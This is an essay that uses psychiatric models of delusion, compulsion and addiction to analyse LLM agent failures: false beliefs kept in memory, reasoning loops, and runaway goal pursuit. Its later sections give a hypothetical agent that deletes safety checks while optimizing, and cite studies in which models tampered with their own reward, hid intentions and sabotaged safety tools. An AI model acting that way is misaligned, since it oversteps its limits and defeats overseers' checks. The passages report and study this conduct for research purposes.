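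Strengthening the assumption first is even more effective. If the agent had been 95% sure that the log was accurate, a single entry would have cut its confidence in the false belief from 90% to 31%. Gershman similarly advises anyone trying to change a person's mind to work on the side assumptions before challenging the central belief.

How much people learn from a result depends on their side assumptions. Gershman describes an experiment in which players chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. In one condition, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, and in the other, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Players learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition, where nobody could have planted them, than in the bandit condition.

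The formula makes the strong simplifying assumption that any error in the log would produce exactly the observed entry. Gershman argues that people do tend to consider a few explanations that fit the facts perfectly, but acknowledges that nobody had systematically tested the account by first measuring people's beliefs and assumptions. His examples are scientific theories, stereotypes, conspiracy theories and other beliefs outside the clinic, so the account shows only that sound reasoning could sustain a delusion.

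### False beliefs in memory

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes long-lasting false beliefs in an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that let the Gemini 2.5 Pro model play. The model's actions stayed in its context for 100 turns, and then a summary replaced them. Every 1,000 turns, the software compressed the summaries again. The context also held a list of goals.

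At one point in the game, the player must give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead, which does not exist in the original. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. Its belief that it needed tea presumably came from training text about the remakes, and so from its weights.

The context could then keep such beliefs going. False information about the game sometimes entered many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, which the report calls context poisoning. The agent then pursued impossible goals and repeated the same false statement, and the misinformation could take a very long time to clear. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini looked for mistakes, but it read the same context and sometimes contributed to the fixations.

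In a second run, the instructions told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Gemini avoided several of the earlier errors, though it may also have lost useful knowledge. The report shows that the problem occurred, but it doesn't count the false beliefs in either run or compare runs that differed only in context, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from rereading.

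Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, made that kind of comparison. They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Each agent spent 30 hours there. Its context and the island were reset every hour, but it kept its memory files. The researchers then compared these agents on four one-hour tasks with 13 others that ran the same model with empty memory files.

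Experience usually helped. When the task was to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the inexperienced ones 3.5. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any inexperienced agent. Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a false note in its files that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead.

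The researchers deleted every mention of that belief from a copy of Agent 7. They ran the edited and intact copies five times each on every task, and the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Because they reran both copies, an unlucky first test cannot explain the difference. The false belief was therefore at least partly responsible for the poor towers.

However, deleting a true note can also improve a score. Agent 1 had correctly noted that jumping before a throw sends a block higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point, but it got more objects up there in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. So an experimenter has to check the note against the world as well as measure the effect of deleting it.

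Agent 7's belief may have lasted because an agent that expects placing blocks to fail will throw them instead, and so will not learn that placing works. Another agent had noted as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again, succeeded and used the rock to reach the highest point. So at least one agent of this type could abandon a false note after testing it.

False beliefs can also last because the evidence for them stays in circulation. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents private memories and a shared simulated web. Some agents promoted fabricated claims, and up to 96% of the others came to accept them. When the promoters stopped, acceptance barely declined, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Countermeasures reduced acceptance from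 84.4% to 27.8% at best. The remaining acceptance might reflect poor evaluation or the accumulated false articles.

### Evidence that has no effect

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulation in which a false belief persisted even though contrary evidence arrived hundreds of times. In the simulated settlement, five workers, which were fixed programs rather than language models, drew water and hauled ore. A central ledger checked every attempted act against the true state of the world and refused impossible ones, giving a reason.

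The researchers told all five workers about a batch of goods that had never existed. They ran the simulation three times in each of three conditions, which differed only in how the workers treated the source of the report:

| Treatment of the source | Futile acts per run |
|---|---|
| Trusted it | 961, 837, 877 |
| Accepted its reports without any check | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusted it | 0, 0, 0 |

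The ledger rejected every attempt to act on the false report. The workers kept trying because their programs didn't use rejections to decide what to do next.

In an earlier experiment in the same settlement, the false belief had a different origin but lasted for the same reason. It came from the workers' own speculation during simulated sleep. In each of three runs, a worker came to believe that a delivered load of ore still needed hauling, and the ledger rejected 813, 835 and 836 of its attempts, respectively.

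This is close to a working model of two-factor theory, with a false report in place of the odd experience and a missing step in place of the failed evaluation. The distrusting workers show that blocking the first factor prevents the problem. The researchers would have to give the same false report to workers that do use refusals to test the second factor.

They came nearest to this in a test with no false report, in which workers competed for a resource that was already reserved. The programmed workers tried 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, while workers controlled by a language model stopped after one, one and three attempts. Marsden and colleagues caution that the difference might be due to the language model's slower pace rather than its reading of the refusals. So a persistent false belief in a language-model agent need not have the same cause as the programmed workers' belief.

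### Belief trapping

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent belief-trapped when it keeps acting without making meaningful progress towards its goal. This definition does not require a false belief, so an agent that correctly believes a door is locked but keeps searching the same drawer for the key is also trapped.

Their remedy, called Progression of States (PoS), makes the agent keep an explicit record of the state of the world, what it still needs to find out and what it still needs to do. A second use of the same model checks each change to the record for contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for conflicts with the evidence. The system then scores the record's health over the most recent steps:

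health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of unresolved items that stayed unresolved throughout those steps, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same state recurred. The system calculates P separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses whichever gives the lower score. If three of four questions stayed open, eight of ten steps brought no progress and R was 0.5, the health score would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. When the score is at or below a set threshold, the system restricts the next action according to how the agent is stuck. For example, an agent repeating a cycle must break it, and one that lacks information must look for evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities.

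The researchers tested PoS with three language models on four sets of tasks. These are the success rates for one of the models, Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Tasks | Full history only | Best rival method | PoS | PoS without evidence checks | PoS without trapping recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Tasks with long contexts (LOCA-Bench) | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
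| Diagnosing software failures (RCA-100) | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 42.4% |

PoS also did best with the other two models. Its recovery rules worked better than a general instruction to recover, which suggests that it helps to identify how an agent is stuck. But on the software failures, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens (units of text) as the agent that read its full history, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

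These results do not show how many trapped agents held false beliefs. The evidence checks are more relevant to that question than the health score, and removing them lowered performance by 14.9 percentage points on the household tasks but by only half a point on medical diagnosis. An experimenter can use the health score to decide when to look for a false belief, but not to determine whether there is one.

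### Finding what keeps the belief in place

An experimenter can investigate the coding agent's belief about uploads in four steps, each with many repeated runs.

The experimenter first starts the agent afresh and gives it a task that is easiest to do by uploading a file. This should show whether the belief is in the agent's weights, as with Gemini's tea, or in its memory files.

Next, the experimenter deletes every mention of the belief from one copy's files and an unrelated note of similar length from another's. If only the first copy starts uploading, the deleted text was sustaining the belief. If the belief later comes back, something is recreating it, such as an outdated manual that the agent keeps consulting, and deletion alone would fix the problem only temporarily.

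The experimenter then inserts the note into the memory of an identical copy that has never worked on the project. If this copy also avoids uploading, the note is enough to cause the behaviour, and the experimenter need not assume that the original agent's history damaged its judgement. If the copy tests the server and corrects the note, something else in the original's history is sustaining the belief, perhaps another note that the logs are often wrong.

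Finally, the experimenter offers contrary evidence and records which assumption the agent gives up. The experimenter first asks how likely the agent thinks it is that the server rejects uploads, that the log is accurate, and that both are true, and then shows it the successful upload. If the agent starts at 90% and 60%, treats the two as independent, and moves to about 78% and 13% after seeing the upload, it is blaming the log about as much as the auxiliary-hypothesis account predicts. The agent's next action is a check on these answers, because an agent that really doubts the log should look for another way to test the server.

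The agent studies described above found false beliefs that lasted and, on the island, a note that affected performance, but none tested whether a language-model agent protects its beliefs by giving up side assumptions.

### What would show a fault in evaluation

Rereading can make a belief persist even when the agent evaluates evidence perfectly. The coding agent might see the successful upload, conclude correctly that the server works, and finish its task without changing the note. In the next session, it reads the note again and has no record of the upload, so the remedy is to correct the file. Cloos and colleagues found that their agents rarely deleted anything from their memory files, so an outdated note could easily survive.

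To rule this out, the experimenter should remove the note once the agent has stated its belief, and keep the contrary evidence in its context. The experimenter should also check that the agent can accurately report what the evidence shows, because otherwise the agent may have failed to read it.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the server rejects uploads, and agrees in advance that two independent checks are each 95% likely to be accurate. Both then show a successful upload. Under the same assumptions as before, the agent's confidence should fall to 31% after one check and 2% after both. If it consistently stays near 90%, and the agent has learned nothing new that casts doubt on the checks, the agent has failed to evaluate the evidence by its own standards.

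An agent may defend its belief by deciding that the checks were faulty, which is reasonable up to a point. After the first check, the agent should raise its probability that this check was wrong from 5% to 34%. An agent that raises it to 90% is blaming the check far more than its own estimates justify.

Researchers can then compare the agent with an identical copy that starts from the same estimates but lacks the agent's history. If the copy has the same fault, the fault was already in the model; otherwise, the history impaired the agent's evaluation.

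The experimenter should also repeat the test on unrelated beliefs. If the agent fails on every topic, that would fit the general breakdown of evaluation that two-factor theory proposes, but it would not resemble the patients who reason normally outside their delusion. If the agent fails only on uploads, it would look more like those patients, and the experimenter would have reason to search its remaining notes and its training for something specific to uploads before concluding that its evaluation is at fault.

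## Telling compulsive repetition from other loops

Correcting a false belief should stop the actions that depend on it. Suppose a coding agent keeps rerunning a failing test, and its user proves that the unchanged program can never pass. If the agent accepts the proof and then runs the test again, a false belief about the test no longer explains the repetition. Similarly, many people with OCD keep washing their hands even though they know that washing them again will achieve nothing.

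Psychiatry has several explanations for compulsive repetition. People with compulsions may be poor at choosing actions based on their outcomes, form habits that are too strong, or be so unsure whether their last check still holds that checking again seems worthwhile. A language model can also get stuck for a simpler reason. The text it has just written makes the same text likely to come next.

### Making the outcome worthless

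The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) traces to experiments on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to it, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with nausea, and puts it back with the lever. The lever now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new by pressing it. A rat with moderate training presses less, which shows that it had been pressing for the pellets. A rat with extensive training keeps pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

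In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011) adapted the test for 21 patients with OCD and 30 healthy people. Participants saw a box with a fruit pictured on its door and learned by trial and error whether the left or the right key opened it. The correct key revealed another fruit inside and earned points. The two groups learned the keys about equally well. The experimenters then announced that some of the fruits inside would now lose them points, and showed the boxes in quick succession. Participants had to open the boxes whose fruits still earned points and leave the others closed.

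The patients pressed for 64% of the boxes with worthless fruits, and the healthy participants for 40%. The groups did not differ reliably for valuable fruits (77% and 72%). Patients with more severe symptoms distinguished less between valuable and worthless fruits.

A questionnaire suggested a reason. On a scale from 0 to 2, the patients scored 1.56 for knowing which key opened each box, close to the healthy participants' 1.68. For knowing which fruit was inside, the patients scored only 0.78, while the healthy participants scored 1.43. One patient said of the keys, "My hands knew what to do with those", but found the fruits much harder to remember. Avoiding a worthless fruit requires knowing which box contains it. The researchers therefore concluded that the patients had weak goal-directed control and so relied on habit. They wrote that their data did not show exaggerated habit formation.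 Nineteen of the 21 patients were taking medication, which may have affected the results.

People with OCD usually know that the extra handwashing is useless, so not knowing what an action leads to is an odd model of compulsion. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, came closer to the clinical picture by weakening the link between an action and its outcome. According to *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, patients reported that their actions now had less effect but still failed to adjust them properly.

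### The two-step task

Devaluation tests whether a person ignores an outcome's value at one moment, while the two-step task uses many choices to estimate how much a person plans. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) used an online version in which players first choose between two pictures. The left picture leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and the right picture does the reverse. Each screen offers two more pictures, each with its own chance of paying 25 cents. Those chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning.

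A reward after a rare transition distinguishes a model-free learner from a planner. Suppose a player picks the left picture, lands unexpectedly on the orange screen and wins. A model-free learner chooses left again because that choice was rewarded. A planner raises its value for the orange screen, which the right picture leads to more often. If it valued both screens at 0.5 and the win raises orange to 0.6, the left picture is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and the right picture is worth 0.57, so the planner switches to the right.

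| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Rare screen, reward | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare screen, no reward | Switches | Repeats first choice |

Among 548 members of the public, each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms was associated with 14% less planning, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Depression and anxiety showed no such association. In a second sample of 1,413 people, OCD symptoms were again associated with less planning, as were eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol problems. Answers to 209 questions from nine questionnaires clustered into three groups: anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thought. Only scores for compulsive behaviour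 and intrusive thought were associated with less planning, with a 17% reduction for each standard deviation increase.

*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* found a similar pattern in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Patients who reported more compulsivity planned less, but an OCD diagnosis made no difference.

The model-free part of the players' behaviour was unrelated to any of the symptoms. Gillan and colleagues warn that this probably isn't evidence against excess habit. Model-free scores don't predict whether people will keep responding after devaluation, although planning scores do, so the task seems to measure goal-directed control reasonably well and habit hardly at all.

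### Excess habit and weak control

If compulsions come from habits that grow too strong, more practice should make an action harder to stop. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce this effect in healthy people and failed each time.

In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when either of two signals warned of a mild shock, one signal for each wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other signal fell by 2, and longer practice made no clear difference. A second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. A third compared 32 with 160 repetitions in a task with rewards. These last two experiments tried and failed to repeat the only published experiment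 in which extensive practice had produced habits in people.

De Wit and colleagues infer that patients who fail these tests probably have weak goal-directed control, because practice seems to have little effect on the results. That is reasonable for a short laboratory task, but a few days of practice in students is weak evidence about someone who has washed in the same way for twenty years. It also doesn't show that patients form habits at the normal rate. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which patients with OCD did as well as healthy people after three trials with each signal, but worse after another 30, which excess habit would explain better than weak goal-directed control.

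Brain imaging has not settled why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are biased towards habit. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that patients' habits were associated with high activity in the caudate nucleus. Because earlier studies link this region to goal-directed behaviour, the paper suggests that the bias comes from a fault there rather than from habits building up faster. *Failure Modes of the Will*, a commentary on the study, notes that the activity might instead reflect futile attempts to override a habit.

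The two accounts may also be compatible. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* argues that weak goal-directed control may allow people to rely more on habit. On that view, habits of ordinary strength would be enough to cause trouble in someone who cannot override them.

### Checking because the world might have changed

In habit accounts, a compulsion is an action without a current purpose. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* explains that in older cognitive-behavioural theories, a compulsion does have a purpose, usually to prevent harm. Fradkin and colleagues proposed a computational account of this kind, in which people with OCD are excessively uncertain about how the world changes from moment to moment.

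A calculation shows how this could produce checking. Suppose a woman locks her door and sees that it is locked. If she thinks it has a one in 10,000 chance of coming unlocked each minute, she should still be 99.7% sure after half an hour that it is locked. If she thinks the chance is one in 50, she should be only 55% sure. Another look makes her certain again, but her certainty starts to fade as soon as she walks away, so checking every half hour is sensible given what she believes about locks.

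*A predictive coding account of OCD* (Moore, 2015) describes a related theory by Szechtman and Woody, in which people normally stop checking when they get a "feeling of knowing" that all is well, but people with OCD don't get this feeling. Whether someone distrusts the lock or lacks the feeling of knowing matters for treatment and testing. A woman who distrusts locks should stop checking if she can always see the bolt, whereas a woman who lacks the feeling might stare at the bolt and remain unsatisfied.

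Devaluation would distinguish both women from someone with a habit. If the house were empty and about to be demolished, a person who checks the door to prevent burglary should stop, while a person with a habit might still try the handle.

The two-step task separates these accounts less well. A player who thinks the left picture leads to the blue screen only 55% of the time has less reason to plan. In the example above, the right picture's advantage shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, so the player will look like a poor planner even if they calculate perfectly. A low planning score could reflect excessive uncertainty about transitions, so researchers would need to ask players to estimate the transition probabilities.

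Some evidence also suggests that unusual goals or beliefs don't explain all compulsive responding. In the imaging experiment, patients understood the task as well as healthy people did. *Failure Modes of the Will* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mistaken goal kept them responding.

### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems for finding out when such models get stuck repeating themselves. Despite the paper's title, this repetition is not circular inference, because a model can repeat a sentence without counting any evidence twice.

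LoopBench has seven kinds of problem. Three require long arithmetic, such as division to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require tracking many dependent steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model must write out every step. Duan and colleagues counted a number loop when repeated digits filled more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop when the same sentence or group of sentences appeared more than a set number of times.

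Averaging their results by type of model, with open models at a medium level of randomness and commercial services at their default settings, gives these rates:

| Type of model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text (3 models) | 18% | 1.3% |
| Trained to follow instructions (5) | 21% | 0.8% |
| Open reasoning models (12) | 20% | 17% |
| Commercial services, reasoning off (6) | 12% | 0.4% |
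| Commercial services, reasoning on (6) | 11% | 1.5% |

Number loops were about as common in models trained only to predict text as in reasoning models, so training to reason does not explain them. Some may not be faults. One published problem is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer includes 700 zeros in a row, and a model that writes each digit as a separate token would be counted as looping if it answered correctly.

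Statement loops were frequent only in the open reasoning models. Four models in DeepSeek's R1-Distill series looped in this way on 25% to 45% of the problems, and the other eight open reasoning models did so on 4% to 13%. Larger models did not consistently loop less. At these settings, no model had loops of either kind in more than 10% of its answers on two ordinary sets of hard questions, one from a mathematics competition and the other from graduate-level subjects.

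The models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had the fewest loops, with statement loops on 0.3% of the problems when reasoning was on. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent gets stuck, though the mechanism may still apply.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops on 61% of the problems when it chose its words with very little randomness, 45% at the medium setting and 4% at the highest. The drop doesn't rule out compulsion, because models of human choice have a randomness parameter too, and raising it would also interrupt a habit, so evidence about what happens inside the language model is more useful.

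### How a statement loop starts and continues

Duan and colleagues examined two of the open models closely and found that a statement loop usually begins when the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. It writes a sentence such as "Wait, let me think differently", tries again and fails again.

Models that fall into a loop repeat ideas before they repeat exact wording. The researchers sorted each model's sentences into 200 groups according to its internal activity while it wrote them. The sentences were cycling through the same few groups well before the first word-for-word repetition, so the models were rephrasing a few ideas.

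Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" became unusually frequent just before the exact repetition began, and the model gave them an unusually large share of its attention. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words help to trigger the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping answers with 50 others can't establish that, because being stuck already could make a model write "Wait" more often. A direct test would be to prevent the model from writing such words and count the loops that still occur.

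Once the exact repetition starts, the model's uncertainty about its next word, measured as entropy, falls almost to zero. For comparison, entropy is 1 bit when the model is choosing between two equally likely words, and about 0.08 bits when one of the two has a probability of 99%. The model's internal activity also becomes nearly identical each time it reaches the same word in the loop.

The attention pattern explains why the loop continues. The two models attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, a pattern Duan and colleagues call a V shape. This normally works well, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies of the same passage, and each copy makes another more likely. If the chance of another repetition reaches 99.9%, the model will repeat the passage about 1,000 more times on average.

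This resembles a limit cycle in dynamical systems theory, a repeating path that a system settles into and follows indefinitely. Huys and colleagues use such ideas to describe mental illness, but they point out that very different components can produce the same dynamics. The firing of a neuron, for example, is also a limit cycle. Finding one in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model shares a mechanism with people who have OCD.

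The closest match among the psychiatric accounts is one that Schulz and Scheuber mention only briefly, in which repetition strengthens recent actions. The attention pattern has a similar effect within a single text. But unlike a person's habit, which outlasts the occasion on which it formed, this kind of loop disappears in a new conversation.

The start of a statement loop looks more like checking without a feeling of knowing, since the model keeps returning to a question it cannot settle. The fall in entropy is compatible with this comparison, because entropy here measures uncertainty about the next word, and a model can assign high probability to writing "I'm not sure". To test whether doubt keeps the loop going, an experimenter could make a separate copy of the run after each cycle and ask the copy how likely its current answer is to be correct. The copies are needed because asking the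 question might itself end the loop.

### Predicting a loop

Because the ideas repeat before the words, a monitor can sometimes give a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score, x, which is higher when the model's internal activity resembles a loop. They then added up the scores with a method called cumulative-sum monitoring:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + x − r)

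The number r is the average score in normal reasoning, so an ordinary sentence leaves the total roughly unchanged. The monitor raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 0, the threshold is 5 and the total must stay above it for three sentences. Scores of 2, −3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 give totals of 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The −3 cancels the first high score, and the alarm comes at the seventh sentence, the third in a row with a total above 5.

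Across eight models, the monitor caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, typically 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the answers that did not loop. Without the rule that the total must stay high, false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

Those figures come from tests in which about half the answers looped. If only 1% of answers looped, a monitor that caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of the rest would raise 2,848 alarms in 10,000 answers, and only 76 would be correct. Stopping the model at every alarm would do more harm than good, but a response that takes little compute, such as having another monitor check the answer, might be worthwhile.

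When Duan and colleagues detected a loop, they inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. This led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to finish its reasoning in 80% of statement loops, and in 88% when they intervened at the early warning. They measured whether the model finished, not whether its answer was correct.

An inserted instruction may end the loop whether or not the model still responds to its goals, because any new sentence breaks up the run of identical text that sustains the loop. An experimenter could test this by inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about the weather. If that worked equally well, the interruption alone would be enough to explain why the loop ended.

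### A devaluation test for agents

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a machine version of the outcome devaluation test, but nobody has run it yet. The experimenter uses rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to make certain responses to certain cues, one copy briefly and the other extensively. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies, and tests both without feedback.

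If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two main accounts of compulsion make different predictions:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores the loss of value | After brief and extended training alike | Only after extended training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response | Agent still ignores the loss of value | Agent responds to the loss of value again |

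Silencing the pathway would be the most informative step, because it tests the mechanism without changing the text the agent reads. But this may be impossible in most current models, because their internal components are hard to separate.

The evidence from patients fits neither account well. In the fruit experiment, patients had poor knowledge of outcomes, as weak control predicts. But Vaghi and colleagues' patients knew that their actions had lost much of their effect, and patients in the avoidance experiment had difficulty only after further practice. Both findings look more like excess habit. An agent could also produce mixed results that neither account as stated would explain, such as ignoring an outcome's loss of value after brief training while knowing exactly which outcome each response produced.

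A language-model agent probably has the abilities the experiment requires. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. But the experiment tests for habits that reward training has built into the weights. Testing whether a language model also repeats whatever is frequent in its context requires a different design.

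For example, the agent could read a record in which it pressed button A 30 times and button B ten times, and won six times with each. Both buttons have earned the same total, but A pays out 20% of the time and B 60%. An agent that keeps choosing A is probably repeating its most frequent action, while one that chooses B is following value. Repeating the test with the labels and the order of the presses changed would show whether the agent prefers the letter A or the most recent action.

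### Which loops fit an account of compulsion

Number loops are best treated as faults of text generation, unless the repetition is the correct answer. They occur in models that were never trained to pursue a goal, and they involve no outcome that an experimenter could make worthless.

Statement loops in reasoning models are also mostly faults of text generation. They may start with something like unresolved doubt, but the attention pattern is enough to explain why they continue. No experiment has shown that habit or a failure of goal-directed control keeps them going.

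Repeated actions by agents are better candidates for compulsive repetition, because an action such as rerunning a test gives the agent a new result to read each time. The repetition can still have a simple cause, as it did in the simulated workers whose programs ignored refusals.

The experimenter should first check whether the coding agent that keeps rerunning its failing test is in a text loop. One copy of the agent keeps the full record of forty identical commands and error messages, while another gets only a short summary of the forty failures and the fact that the program hasn't changed. If only the first copy reruns the test, the long record is sustaining the repetition. The experimenter can then replace the identical entries with differently worded ones of the same length to test whether the repeated text or the length of the record is responsible. In either case, the practical remedy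 is to shorten the record.

If both copies continue, the experimenter can make the outcome worthless by telling the agent that the user has abandoned the feature and no longer needs the test result. If the agent then stops, it was running the test for a purpose. It may have doubted that the last result still held. If so, a permanent display of the program's current status should also have stopped it.

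Suppose instead that the agent correctly explains that the result is useless and unwanted, then runs the test again. If it does this consistently, and its instructions don't require the test, its behaviour fits the observable part of compulsion. The experimenter would then have good reason to compare copies from earlier and later in the agent's training. Repetition that appears only after long training would point to habit, while repetition present from the start would point to weak control.

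## Finding the cause of runaway goal pursuit

Some agents go wrong by doing too much of something useful. Suppose a user asks the coding agent to make a program faster. The agent keeps optimizing long after the program is fast enough, and eventually deletes safety checks to save a few milliseconds. It may have had the wrong goal from the start, it may believe the user allows the deletions, or it may be unable to stop pursuing a goal that no longer matters.

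The closest comparison in psychiatry is addiction, in which people pursue a drug even as it increasingly harms the rest of their lives. In the best-known computational model of addiction, a fault in learning causes this behavior.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary value learning, the prediction error shrinks as the agent's estimate improves. Once the agent expects exactly the reward it gets, the error is zero and learning stops. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. Dopamine seems to carry the prediction error, and drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly. The brain therefore gets a signal that the outcome was better than expected, however much it expected. The model's prediction error is

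δ = max{ γᵈ [ R + V(s′) ] − V(s) + D, D }

V and R are value and reward, as in ordinary value learning. The factor γᵈ discounts rewards that come after a delay d. D is the dopamine surge from the drug. The error is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so it can never fall below D. Without a drug, the model uses the ordinary formula.

Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. Suppose there is no delay, the next situation is worth nothing, and the agent adds half of each error to its value estimate. The first use of the drug gives an error of 1 − 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, so the value rises from 0 to 0.5125. The second gives 1 − 0.5125 + 0.025 = 0.5125, and the value rises to 0.769. The sixth use takes the value past 1. From then on the error stays at 0.025, so every further use adds 0.0125.

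| Times received | Value of an ordinary reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.769 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 1.009 |
| 86 | 1.000 | 2.009 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 13.434 |

The agent chooses between actions in proportion to their values. If the alternative is an ordinary reward worth 2, which is larger than the drug's reward, the agent still picks the drug about a third of the time after six uses, half the time after 86, and 87% of the time after 1,000.

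The model predicts that drug users respond less to price as they gain experience with the drug, so paying people to abstain should work best early on. It also predicts that the drug will keep producing a dopamine response after the user has learned to expect it. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, reports that recordings from animals taking cocaine support this second prediction, but results in people are less clear.

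Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows without limit, since the body adapts to a drug. In a variant where each use weakened dopamine's effect by 1%, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

### Faulty learning and a badly chosen reward

If the drug simply added 0.025 to the reward, the value would settle at 1.025 and learning would stop. The same happens in an agent whose designers have misspecified its reward. The agent accurately learns the value of what they rewarded, and the fault is in the reward they chose.

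Schulz and Dayan illustrate this "wrong problem" with Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its learning works perfectly, but it never stops because its reward has no upper limit. They note that drugs can cause similar problems by hijacking the brain's reward signal. But retraining the paperclip agent with a better reward should help, whereas Redish's agent would keep overvaluing anything that triggered the surge.

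In a program that learns by trial and error, an engineer can read the prediction errors directly. If the reward is misspecified, the errors average about zero once the agent has learned the task. In Redish's model, they stay positive every time the agent gets the drug. Ordinary training software doesn't keep the error above a positive minimum, so a misspecified reward is the more likely cause of runaway behaviour in such a program.

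Redish's model is even less likely to explain why a language-model agent escalates within one conversation, because the agent's weights stay fixed. A learning fault of this kind would have had to occur during training.

Training a model on a misspecified reward can affect its behavior well beyond the original task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that language models rewarded for simple shortcuts occasionally later tampered with their own reward without being trained to. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a related 2025 result from Anthropic, in which an experimental model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools.

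An agent that tampers with its reward looks a little like a drug user, because it gets the signal without the achievement the signal is supposed to measure. But its learning may still be sound, because if it sets its reward to 100 and then estimates a value of 100, the estimate is correct.

### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for three signs of problem gambling in language models: losing control of bet sizes, betting more to recover losses, and raising their own targets during play. They use "addiction-like" to describe behaviour and don't claim that the models crave anything.

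Six models played a slot machine, starting each game with $100. The machine paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and the best way to keep the money was not to play. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. Each set of games was spread over 32 versions of the prompt.

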